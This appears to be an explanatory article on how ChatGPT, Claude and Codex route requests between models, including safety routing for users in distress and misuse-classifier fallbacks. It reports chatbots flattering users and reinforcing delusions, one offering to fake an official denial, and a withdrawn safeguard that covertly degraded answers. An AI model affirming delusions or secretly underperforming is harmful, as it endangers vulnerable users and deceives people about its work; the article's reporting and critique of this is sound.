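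Limits also affect how much thinking people choose or receive. OpenAI warns that on the Business plan, the reasoning ChatGPT adds automatically may use up the user's reasoning allowance. Users can turn off this automatic reasoning with the "Higher intelligence" setting. Under GPT-5.5, automatic switches did not count towards the limit for manual use. Atom Heart Magazine's *ChatGPT passa a GPT-6.2 Sol* reports that from December 2026 the Medium and High levels in Chat will draw on the same allowance as Work and Codex, while Instant will not. OpenAI's help page still described the allowances as separate in late November. If the report is right, a programmer who needs the allowance for Codex will have a reason to use Instant for Chat questions, even difficult ones.

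### The promise of a single model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it wrote that it planned to integrate the abilities of its fast and reasoning models into a single model "in the near future". For several months, however, it kept releasing the two separately. In March 2026, according to 9to5Mac's list of releases, GPT-5.3 Instant appeared two days before GPT-5.4 Thinking, so ChatGPT's fast and reasoning models had different version numbers. In June, OpenAI still described GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT as an "auto-switching system" that brought several models together.

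The merger came on 6 August 2026, one day short of a year after the launch. The same model now gives Plus and Pro subscribers both instant answers and deeper reasoning, according to *改进 ChatGPT 中的 GPT‑5.6 Sol,并扩大免费用户的使用权限* (2026), the Chinese version of OpenAI's announcement. Some press reports made the weaker claim that the two would feel like one model. The use of GPT-6 Sol at all the ordinary levels is consistent with OpenAI's claim. Free users also have one model, Luna, for both purposes. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for this, because they cannot inspect the weights.

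OpenAI has therefore combined quick answers and long reasoning in one network, which is one reading of what it promised. If the promise was that ChatGPT would become a single model, OpenAI has not kept it. The Pro level still runs on Astra, free users have a different model from subscribers, and users who reach a limit can be switched to another. ChatGPT also switched models for sensitive conversations, regardless of difficulty.

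After the merger, automatic selection at the ordinary levels only has to set how long the model thinks, as the Business setting apparently does. Plus and Pro subscribers have no such setting on the web and choose the level with the slider. The old router may remain in use longest in large organisations, since OpenAI says Enterprise customers may keep the existing menu until they get the new controls.

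### Other companies' chatbots

Other companies also routed questions by difficulty in 2025. Microsoft added GPT-5 to its Copilot chatbot the day the model launched, with a "Smart" mode that gave a quick or a deep answer depending on what the question needed. A few days later, xAI opened Grok 4 to free users through an Auto mode that sent it complex questions, and offered an Expert mode that always used Grok 4. At the end of 2025, users of Google's Gemini app had to choose between Fast, Thinking and Pro themselves, while AI Mode in Google Search could automatically send a subscriber's hardest questions to Gemini 3.

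## Why does ChatGPT send sensitive conversations to other models, and does it help?

OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to other models in September 2025, after relatives and journalists had linked several deaths to chatbot use. In the company's own tests, the model that handled these conversations from October gave far fewer harmful answers than its previous version. The effect of the switching itself is unknown, because OpenAI's reports don't include how often the router detected a person in distress or how often it switched models for someone who was fine.

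### The deaths and the September plan

In the summer of 2025, newspapers reported on people who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) cites cases that ended in hospital and a few that ended in suicide. On 18 August, Laura Reiley wrote in The New York Times about what her daughter had told ChatGPT before taking her own life. Later that month, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their teenage son, who had talked to ChatGPT for months. The chatbot allegedly offered to help with a suicide note, according to heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*. These are claims in a lawsuit, and nobody can tell from a chat log alone what caused a death.

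Many of the reports described a chatbot that agreed with whatever the user believed. GPT-4o was particularly known for this. According to The Decoder, the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had made it so agreeable that it affirmed even suicidal feelings. Paying users could still choose GPT-4o in September.

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI published *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, a plan for the next 120 days. When ChatGPT detected signs of "acute distress", it would pass the conversation to a reasoning model such as gpt-5-thinking, whatever model the user had selected. OpenAI also promised parental controls within a month. The plan doesn't mention the lawsuit, but Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, described the measures as a response to incidents in which ChatGPT had validated delusions.

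OpenAI expected reasoning models to do better because it trains them with a method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the company's safety rules and practises reasoning about them before it answers. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models followed the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts, which are messages written to get around safeguards.

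That evidence was only partly relevant. Someone in despair is rarely trying to outwit the software, so resistance to manipulation matters less here than with a would-be criminal. Following rules consistently is more useful, but only if the rules cover how to respond to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. OpenAI had not yet published a test of such conversations, and created one for an update in October.

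### What users found in late September

OpenAI said in its September plan that the routing would start "soon" but gave no date, and users noticed it before the company explained it. According to an account quoted in *ChatGPT 4o already back for Plus users* (2025), people saw from the night of 25 September that their answers were coming from models other than the ones shown on their screens. Users found the label gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented, in the technical data for some of these answers.

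In a reply on X on 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing "a new safety routing system" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system could switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for sensitive conversations. It decided separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked, though its answer may not be reliable.

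Suppose a woman is using GPT-4o to plan a holiday and mentions that it will be her first since her husband died. GPT-5 might answer that message, and GPT-4o might answer her next one, about train times. She shows no sign of a crisis, so the September plan, which was for "acute distress", would not obviously have covered her. Turley's statement would, because he described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", a much wider category. Both phrases are OpenAI's own, but neither defines the threshold, as heise online pointed out.

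Other details rest only on what users observed. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), written by a pseudonymous user, reviews 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, which was called Nexus in the conversations. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with GPT-5, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to gpt-5-chat-safety. A question about whether Nexus and the underlying language model had different views also caused a switch. Lex concluded that the router reacted to affection and to questions about the chatbot's identity, even when the user was cheerful.

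Lex called the evidence "irrefutable", which is too strong for 48 exchanges from one tester. The two requests for a summary are a useful comparison, but the messages before them may have differed, and a router can take those into account. Lex also picked out the messages that had triggered a switch, so the analysis can't show how many friendly messages weren't switched. It's still likely that some harmless messages were switched, because one clear case is enough to show that.

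The Decoder reported a second label, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to appear when a request might be illegal. Turley mentioned neither label in his statement. The GPT-5 model he described may well be gpt-5-chat-safety, which may be an early version of the model OpenAI released a week later, but his statement doesn't establish either connection.

### From a reasoning model to a fast one

In its release note of 3 October, OpenAI said it had moved sensitive conversations to the updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said did as well as GPT-5 Thinking and answered sooner. This reversed its September plan, made about a month earlier, which had favoured reasoning models because they took time to think. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), published later in October, confirmed that the company had rerouted such conversations from other models to "safer models".

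The best evidence on the new destination is in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the August and October versions of Instant. The main measure, not_unsafe, is the share of test answers that don't break OpenAI's content policy, as graded by a language model. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 0.507 to 0.976 on conversations about unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

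People using ChatGPT would have seen far fewer bad answers than these scores suggest, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. That also makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. A test made from one model's failures gives that model a low score by design, while another model that is no better overall will tend to score higher because it fails on different conversations. The rise from 27% to 93% is too large to be explained by this alone, but fresh conversations would have made a fairer comparison.

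OpenAI didn't include the reasoning model in the October comparison, so readers could not check the claim that Instant now performed just as well. OpenAI published the figures on 12 November in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Higher scores are better.

| Type of conversation | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, October |
|---|---|---|---|
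| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 0.251 | 0.466 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.812 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.893 | 0.959 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.858 | 0.979 | 0.943 |

The September plan was an improvement on these measures, since the reasoning model beat the August version of Instant in every row. But the reasoning model's responses still broke the policy in more than half of the hard conversations about delusions, psychosis or mania. The October version of Instant did far better on those conversations, but worse than the reasoning model on self-harm, the subject of the Raine lawsuit. A router that could tell the two subjects apart might therefore do best by sending conversations about delusions to Instant and those about suicidal intent to Thinking.

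The release note mentions only Auto and non-reasoning models, so users who had selected Thinking themselves apparently stayed with it. Someone in a manic episode who chose Thinking, which sounds like the more careful model, could therefore have got the weaker of the two for that condition.

Small differences between these scores are not very reliable. The August version of Instant scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in the October document and 0.688 in the November one, although OpenAI presented it as the same model. The test or the grading must have changed, and OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change. The improvement on self-harm intent, from 0.874 to 0.933, appears in the October document but not the November one. The large gain on delusions appears in both.

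Replacing the fast model can also undo part of an earlier gain. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November, scored 0.883 on delusions, psychosis and mania and 0.945 on emotional reliance, both slightly below the October version. Early measurements from live use suggested a small improvement on the first and a decline on the second, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI said it could also route conversations to "specific safer models" if the live results showed a need.

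### What clinicians and outside testers found

Most of the scores above compare GPT-5 models with each other, but a comparison with GPT-4o matters more for someone whose conversation moved away from that model. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations.

| Type of conversation | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
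| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% | 677 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 630 |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 507 |

These are relative reductions. For every 100 undesired answers from GPT-4o on psychosis or mania, the new model would have given about 61. OpenAI didn't say what share of GPT-4o's answers the clinicians rejected, so the table doesn't show how often the new model still failed.

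The clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of the answers. That is more than the roughly 50% expected by chance, but they still disagreed on about one answer in four. The grading model's score of 0.926 therefore depends on one definition of a good answer, and some qualified people would use another.

The clinicians belonged to a network OpenAI had assembled, and its members had also written ideal answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI trained the new model to follow guidelines the experts had reviewed, then scored it against the same guidelines. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but it doesn't show whether clinicians with no part in the work would have seen as much improvement.

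Kirgis and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, offer some independent support. They had an AI model play a user who was drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories, over 20 turns in each of 14 scenarios. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5 Instant. They also tested the chat version of GPT-5 through the API in early October and compared their own results with those from a similar test in mid-August. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviour was well ahead by October. Kirgis and colleagues present this as a warning that models can change without a new name. The timing also fits OpenAI's update of 3 October, so the change may be outside evidence that the update worked.

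GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn in these tests and rarely contradicted him. In one conversation, the simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with it.

### What the tests leave out

All of these results describe how a model handles the sensitive conversations it receives. They don't measure whether the router sends it the right ones. If the router misses a person in crisis, the original model answers, even if the other model would have responded better.

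OpenAI's tests resemble a handover in one respect. According to the November addendum, the test conversations are typically very long, and the earlier turns contain bad answers from past models. A destination model that takes over from GPT-4o halfway through a conversation may also have to disagree with what ChatGPT has already told the user. The high scores suggest that the October version could do this. The tests don't cover what happens when the switch ends and GPT-4o answers again.

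Another result from Kirgis and colleagues is the closest thing to outside evidence about the routing. They tested GPT-4o both in ChatGPT and through the API, where they saw no sign that the router was active. GPT-4o reinforced delusions about half as much in ChatGPT as through the API, and referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. It also did better in the scenarios about mania and psychosis than in those about conspiracies, as we would expect if a router was switching models when messages sounded emotional.

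But the routing is only one possible cause. ChatGPT also has its own standing instructions and filters, and the version of GPT-4o may have differed. If the routing caused the gap, the benefit didn't last. The two versions differed greatly in how much they reinforced delusions at the start, but differed little from about the fifteenth turn. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT calmed the user for about five turns, then abruptly began to escalate.

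### Why most switches could be false alarms

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when the condition is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would flag 90 messages correctly and about 10,000 wrongly in every million.

| | Signs of psychosis or mania | No such signs |
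|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 999,900 |
| Switched to another model | 90 | 9,999 |
| Left with the original model | 10 | 989,901 |

The detector makes 90 correct switches and 9,999 wrong ones, so fewer than one switch in a hundred involves a person with these signs. Both error rates are invented for the example, and OpenAI's reports don't give the real ones. But the company acknowledged the problem in a footnote, comparing its system to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones.

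A better detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other messages would make about 1,000 wrong switches, or 11 for every right one. Looking for more conditions at once also improves the ratio. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.03% contain signs of heightened emotional attachment. With some overlap, the three groups make up at most 900 messages in a million, so the original detector would make at most 810 right switches and about 10,000 wrong ones.

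False alarms could explain much of what users noticed in September, even if OpenAI never intended to police friendliness. Whether switching the cheerful message to Nexus counts as a false alarm depends on how the policy is worded. The switch is a mistake if the router is meant to detect acute distress, but it may be what OpenAI intended if the router is meant to detect emotional topics, although the user is no more in need of help in that case.

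Whether one useful switch justifies 111 needless ones depends on the effects of each. A useful switch might keep somebody from acting on a delusion, while a needless one gives the user one reply, or perhaps a few, in a different style. Many people would accept that trade if the destination model helps and the needless switches do little harm. The users who protested mainly disputed that the harm was small.

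### The argument over consent

Paying users objected that OpenAI was overriding the choice of model they had paid for. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater" and reported that users could not turn the switching off. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that they could not lock a chat to GPT-4o and that the more restricted replacement was affecting ongoing work.

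In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 21% opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that covers routing, safety filters and changed settings, and 20% asked for more control over the choice of model. Only 1% asked for compensation or a similar remedy, so choice seems to have mattered more to this group than money.

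The posts came from 6,270 accounts using a campaign's hashtag, so they show what the objectors wanted but not how many ChatGPT users agreed. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories, and Wu has not yet tested how reliably it sorted the demands.

OpenAI can point out that it announced in its September plan that the routing would apply whatever model a person had selected. But the plan referred to acute distress, and a subscriber who had never read it would have seen "GPT-4o" on the screen while another model answered. Lex argued that supplying a different model from the one selected could count as a deceptive practice under Australian consumer law, but cited no ruling to that effect.

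The objection is stronger against not telling users about the switch than against the switch itself. OpenAI could have put a line above the reply saying that another model had written it, and the person in crisis would still have got the safer answer. A notice does carry some risk, because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts might think they had said something wrong and say less next time. A trial could show whether this happens, but Turley mentioned no trial in the statement and gave no other reason for leaving out a notice.

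Letting users turn off routing is harder to justify when it is triggered by distress than when it is triggered by misuse, as with Anthropic's fallbacks, which users can turn off. One of the simulated users in Kirgis and colleagues' tests has slept for two hours, believes that the elevators are responding to his thoughts, and wants a list of difficult tasks to do while the feeling lasts. A person in that state feels wonderful and is unlikely to choose a model that tells him to rest, so his choice of model is a poor guide to what he would want a week later.

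The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that adults have psychotic episodes too, and a company that knows how many of its users may be in crisis has some duty to act. Nield compared the experience of being rerouted to watching television with parental controls on and no children in the house, and The Decoder reported complaints that OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children and restricting everyone. Kirgis and colleagues cite Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users in October 2025. By OpenAI's estimates, about 560,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 1.2 million would have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

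But the duty extends only to people who may be in danger. It doesn't justify switching models when someone is grieving, flirting or thanking the chatbot by name. Routing these messages treats ordinary feelings as symptoms, which users resented. In 13% of the posts containing a demand in Wu's collection, people objected to attempts to stigmatise or discredit GPT-4o users, for example by calling them addicted or delusional.

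OpenAI's case also rests on GPT-4o's faults, for which there is good evidence. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o told a simulated user with doubts about vaccines that he was not imagining a conspiracy, offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo, and then proposed a fake official denial to go with it. The clinicians' comparisons are further evidence of GPT-4o's faults.

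OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o despite these faults, and routing was a compromise that let people keep the model they had asked for except when a conversation seemed risky. The compromise fails when the risk doesn't look emotional. Someone who calmly asks for help tracing a vaccine cover-up may never trigger a distress detector, and in all five conspiracy scenarios GPT-4o's harmful behaviour outweighed its helpful behaviour, even in ChatGPT.

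Complaints about broken continuity are the hardest to assess. Switching models for one message can change the tone in the middle of an intimate conversation, and the users who mind this most may include those the switch is meant to protect. Some of the coldness users describe may be caution. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, using 2,100 answers to 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. The models differed mainly in how they balanced caution against engagement, rather than in how well they recognised and responded to feelings. However, the study didn't cover GPT-5 Instant or Thinking, and it used a single model for each conversation, so it can't show how users experience a switch partway through.

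### Safety routing in 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, together with GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 versions of Instant and Thinking. GPT-4o was the main model that people had objected to being moved away from. The retirement also removed the October version of Instant, so the scores in OpenAI's addendum no longer describe the default model. If ChatGPT still sent sensitive conversations to the current Instant model, people who already had it as their default stayed on the same model.

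In January, OpenAI also began estimating users' ages from signals such as the times of day when an account is active. It gives extra safeguards to users it estimates are under 18, and adults it misjudges can verify their age with a selfie. Estimating age may reduce the need to apply rules for teenagers to everyone, but it doesn't help identify adults in crisis.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a different approach. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can take into account when it answers. In OpenAI's tests, these summaries and related training improved GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe answers by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. The announcement doesn't mention routing, and it is unclear whether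 ChatGPT still switches models for people in distress.

The summaries avoid the complaint about continuity, because the same model keeps answering. They may also catch cases that a router would miss if it saw only the current conversation, such as a harmless-looking question about medicine doses from someone who had talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. But they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its own tests, so some contain errors. A mistaken summary can affect answers in later conversations until it expires, whereas a false alarm in routing affects the message that set it off.

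## What happens when a safeguard hands a request to a weaker model?

When a misuse check triggers a fallback, the company wants the request to go to a model that is less capable in the dangerous field. By contrast, when ChatGPT moved a conversation about despair to another model, OpenAI expected that model to give a better answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with misuse fallbacks on 9 June 2026. OpenAI had been doing something similar since February in Codex, its tool for programmers.

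### Why the weaker model is the safer choice

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners, beginning with organisations that defend critical software. It added classifiers to the model before offering it to everyone else as Fable 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group develop chemical or biological weapons, though it could not replace most of the world-class experts such work requires.

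The weaker model has to be good enough to help honest users but not good enough to add much to a dangerous project. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 was the first choice because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, so it may refuse as well.

When a safeguard on Fable 5 wrongly flags a request, an honest user gets a less capable model by design. In distress routing, by contrast, even a needless switch leads to a model the company trusts with the subject. If the safeguard misses a dangerous request, someone with bad intentions gets the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic considered a miss far worse than a false alarm, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users.

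### From the flag to the answer

Suppose a hospital's security engineer reads about a new flaw in its booking software and asks Fable 5 to write code that demonstrates the flaw.

1. Classifiers check the request. At launch, the ones that led to a fallback covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means extracting the model's reasoning in order to train a copy.

2. The cybersecurity classifier flags her request, because the same code could be used to attack the hospital. It has no reliable way to tell that she works there.

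3. The app sends the request to Opus 4.8 and shows her a notice that the model has changed.

4. Opus 4.8 answers, unless its own safeguards block the request too. In that case she can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which is meant for people with a legitimate defensive purpose.

5. If she returns to Fable 5 in the same conversation, the classifier may fire again even on an unrelated question, because her first request is still part of the text that the model reads.

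By default, the API refuses a request that triggers the safeguard. The developer's program receives a response with the status code 200, which normally means success, and a field that marks the response as a refusal. A program that checks only the status code could treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers who want a fallback have to ask for it in every request, and that no setting covers a whole account. They warn that features such as a "retry" button often build their own requests and may leave the fallback out. A user's first attempt might then get an answer from Opus 4.8, while the retry gets a refusal.

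Sometimes only part of a conversation switches models. When several agents (copies of the model working on parts of a task) share a session, only the blocked agent moves to Opus 4.8. If a block comes midway through an answer, Opus 4.8 can continue from the unfinished text, so two models may write one reply.

Anthropic's default for developers is sensibly cautious, because a company that has tested its software only with Fable 5 may prefer a refusal to an answer from a model it has never tried. But a customer of a badly written app may get no answer to a harmless question about a virus.

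### What was invisible at launch

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. It covered work on developing frontier (the most advanced) language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that spread training across many machines. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that, for these requests, "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Instead, the safeguard would limit how well Fable 5 answered, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

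The card listed three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors alter the model's internal activity while it writes, to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights.

On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic abandoned the hidden safeguard. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the apology the company gave in a statement to WIRED and a longer statement from its developer account on X. Starting that week, flagged requests about frontier development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. Anthropic rewrote the system card to match and recorded the change in its changelog.

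Later accounts disagree about what had been hidden. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, says that when Fable 5 refused a request about AI development, the request went to a less capable model without the user's knowledge. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Fable 5 degraded its own answers. The second account is correct, because the original card explicitly ruled out a fallback. The confusion is understandable, since anyone who read about an "invisible" safeguard and then opened the revised card would have found a fallback to Opus described there.

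Weakening a model can also be close to swapping it for another. The first two methods weaken the model without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes some of the weights, so strictly speaking, a different model would have answered under the name Fable 5. Anthropic didn't specify which method it used for which requests.

Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) makes the broader claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also silently swapped models for requests about security and biology. Hyrax sells software that checks code, and its article recommends such checks as the remedy. The original card contrasted the hidden safeguard with the visible ones for these subjects. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted at the time that the security and biology filters told users when they were triggered, and that examples were spreading online.

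The complaint about Claude Code is partly right, however. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, the tool recorded a switch in a separate log entry, not in the text of the answer, so a program that collected only the answers would have missed it.

### Was there a good reason to hide it?

Anthropic hid the safeguard because users who see every block can learn by trial where the limits are. A visible safeguard therefore needs a robust classifier, which takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer innocent requests. Anthropic chose it to release Fable 5 quickly.

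This argument has some force, but a hidden safeguard makes each mistake worse. If a university researcher asks Fable 5 to help speed up a training system and gets deliberately poor advice, he may conclude that the method doesn't work and drop it. With a notice, he could use another model or ask a colleague. He also can't report a false alarm he doesn't know about, so Anthropic would have had little chance of learning from users how often the safeguard went wrong.

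Anthropic's later experience weakens the argument further. By September 2026, Anthropic listed frontier development among the subjects where its classifiers had the lowest false-alarm rates. It has not published the rates, but if the ranking is right, a visible safeguard became fairly precise within three months.

Critics also disputed whether the safeguard should exist. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development at companies with weaker precautions, and pointed out that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentions the suspicion that Anthropic wanted to keep its models from helping its competitors. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the secrecy "a serious mistake" and credited Anthropic with correcting it within 48 hours. Willison also welcomed the correction but would have preferred Anthropic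 to drop this category of refusals entirely.

The safety case is weaker here than for biology. A weapon made with a model's help could kill people directly, whereas help with a training system causes harm only if somebody later uses it to build a dangerous model. Anthropic described the severity of the risk as uncertain. The company also has a commercial interest in the restriction, which is another reason to make the restriction visible.

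### The biology update and later models

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier for Fable 5. The classifier learns from written rules about which content to allow. Anthropic rewrote these rules with advice from internal and external experts, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

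That figure counts all biology fallbacks, including the justified ones, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from fewer false alarms. Suppose 1,000 requests fell back before the update and 100 of them were risky. After an 85% drop, 150 of those requests would still fall back. If the 150 include all 100 risky requests, false alarms have dropped from 900 to 50. If they include only 80, Fable 5 now answers 20 risky requests that used to go to the weaker model.

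Anthropic addressed this by checking that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. "Generally" allows for some misses, and the announcement doesn't give a rate. Most of the reduction still probably came from fewer false alarms, because the first version had blocked nearly everything to do with biology. Users such as patients asking about blood tests benefited most. Professional biologists gained much less, since questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, now Opus 5.

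Later models have their own sets of fallbacks. The table shows the arrangement that Anthropic described in the autumn of 2026.

| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
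| Distillation | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to new biological dangers, and gives it biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, Anthropic restricts Opus 5 itself, so requests go to the model before it. The choice of fallback model therefore depends on how capable each model is in the subject of the request.

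The cybersecurity checks have also become narrower. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that flagged requests to Opus 5 fall back to a weaker model less often than those to Fable 5. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model would look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 does.

### Pausing instead of switching

Users can turn off automatic switching on both the Fable and Opus models through the setting "Switch models when a message is flagged", which is on by default. When it is off, Anthropic pauses the conversation after a block that would have led to a fallback. The user can then retry with the original model or send the message to a weaker one.

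Turning the setting off doesn't give anyone more access to Fable 5, because the classifiers run either way. The setting only determines whether a flagged request goes to a second model or pauses the session. A lawyer who has to record which model helped draft a document may prefer the pause. Someone who leaves Claude Code working overnight may prefer switching, because a false alarm at midnight would otherwise stop the job until morning. With switching on, the work would be finished by then, but they would have to check which parts came from a different model.

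### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

OpenAI began moving cybersecurity requests to a weaker model four months before Fable 5 appeared. It announced in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (5 February 2026) that some requests with "elevated cyber risk" might go from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classed as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

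The announcement made the policy public, but not every user could see when it was applied to them. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a notice appeared at first only in the newest test version of the Codex command-line tool, and other versions were due to get it within days. The name of the model that answered was visible in the request logs.

One programmer discovered the switch through such logs. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, he wrote that on 12 February Codex had suddenly become slower and felt very different. He turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The log did not record why, so OpenAI's cybersecurity check is only the likely cause. Still, a week after the launch, a paying user could receive another model's work without noticing a message about it.

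OpenAI's checks also applied to whole accounts at first, so a suspicious request could presumably affect harmless work that came after it. A flagged customer could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that involves verifying one's identity. Because joining would not suit everyone, OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

The launch figures give an idea of what such a user lost. OpenAI ran each model at its highest reasoning effort.

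| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | 77.6% | 67.7% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 64.7% | 37.9% |
| Working in a command-line terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.8% | 55.6% |

The gap was about 10 percentage points in cybersecurity and about 27 in operating a computer. Points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, and the cybersecurity challenges may miss the abilities that worried OpenAI most. But the figures suggest that GPT-5.2 was a poorly targeted safeguard, since it was only somewhat weaker at the dangerous skill and much weaker at some harmless ones. Users would have lost little on ordinary software engineering.

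OpenAI's later messages to users describe other responses. One example it published for GPT-5.5 is a notice that the chat was flagged, with an invitation to join Trusted Access. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI may tell users that a request needs extra safety checks and that they can retry with a faster model that may be less capable. The user decides whether to switch, much as with Anthropic's pause. According to a thread on OpenAI's forum, the company has withdrawn GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2 from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, so they no longer have the original pairing. It is unclear whether Codex still switches models automatically.

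When a safeguard is triggered in OpenAI's API, OpenAI doesn't switch the developer to another model or offer to. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers models up to GPT-6 Cyber, says that suspicious activity above a certain level leads to an error and a temporary loss of access. If a developer hasn't given each customer a separate identifier, one person's activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access. Sending only the suspicious request to a weaker model would be much less disruptive.

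### Is a weaker answer better than none?

For an ordinary question, a weaker model's answer is usually better than a refusal. Anthropic argued in its launch post, which Interconnects quotes, that a reply from Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's leading widely available model until Fable 5 appeared, so a student asking how vaccines work would lose very little. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI, a testing company, measured 93% accuracy with the fallback on and 56% when it counted every refusal as a failure.

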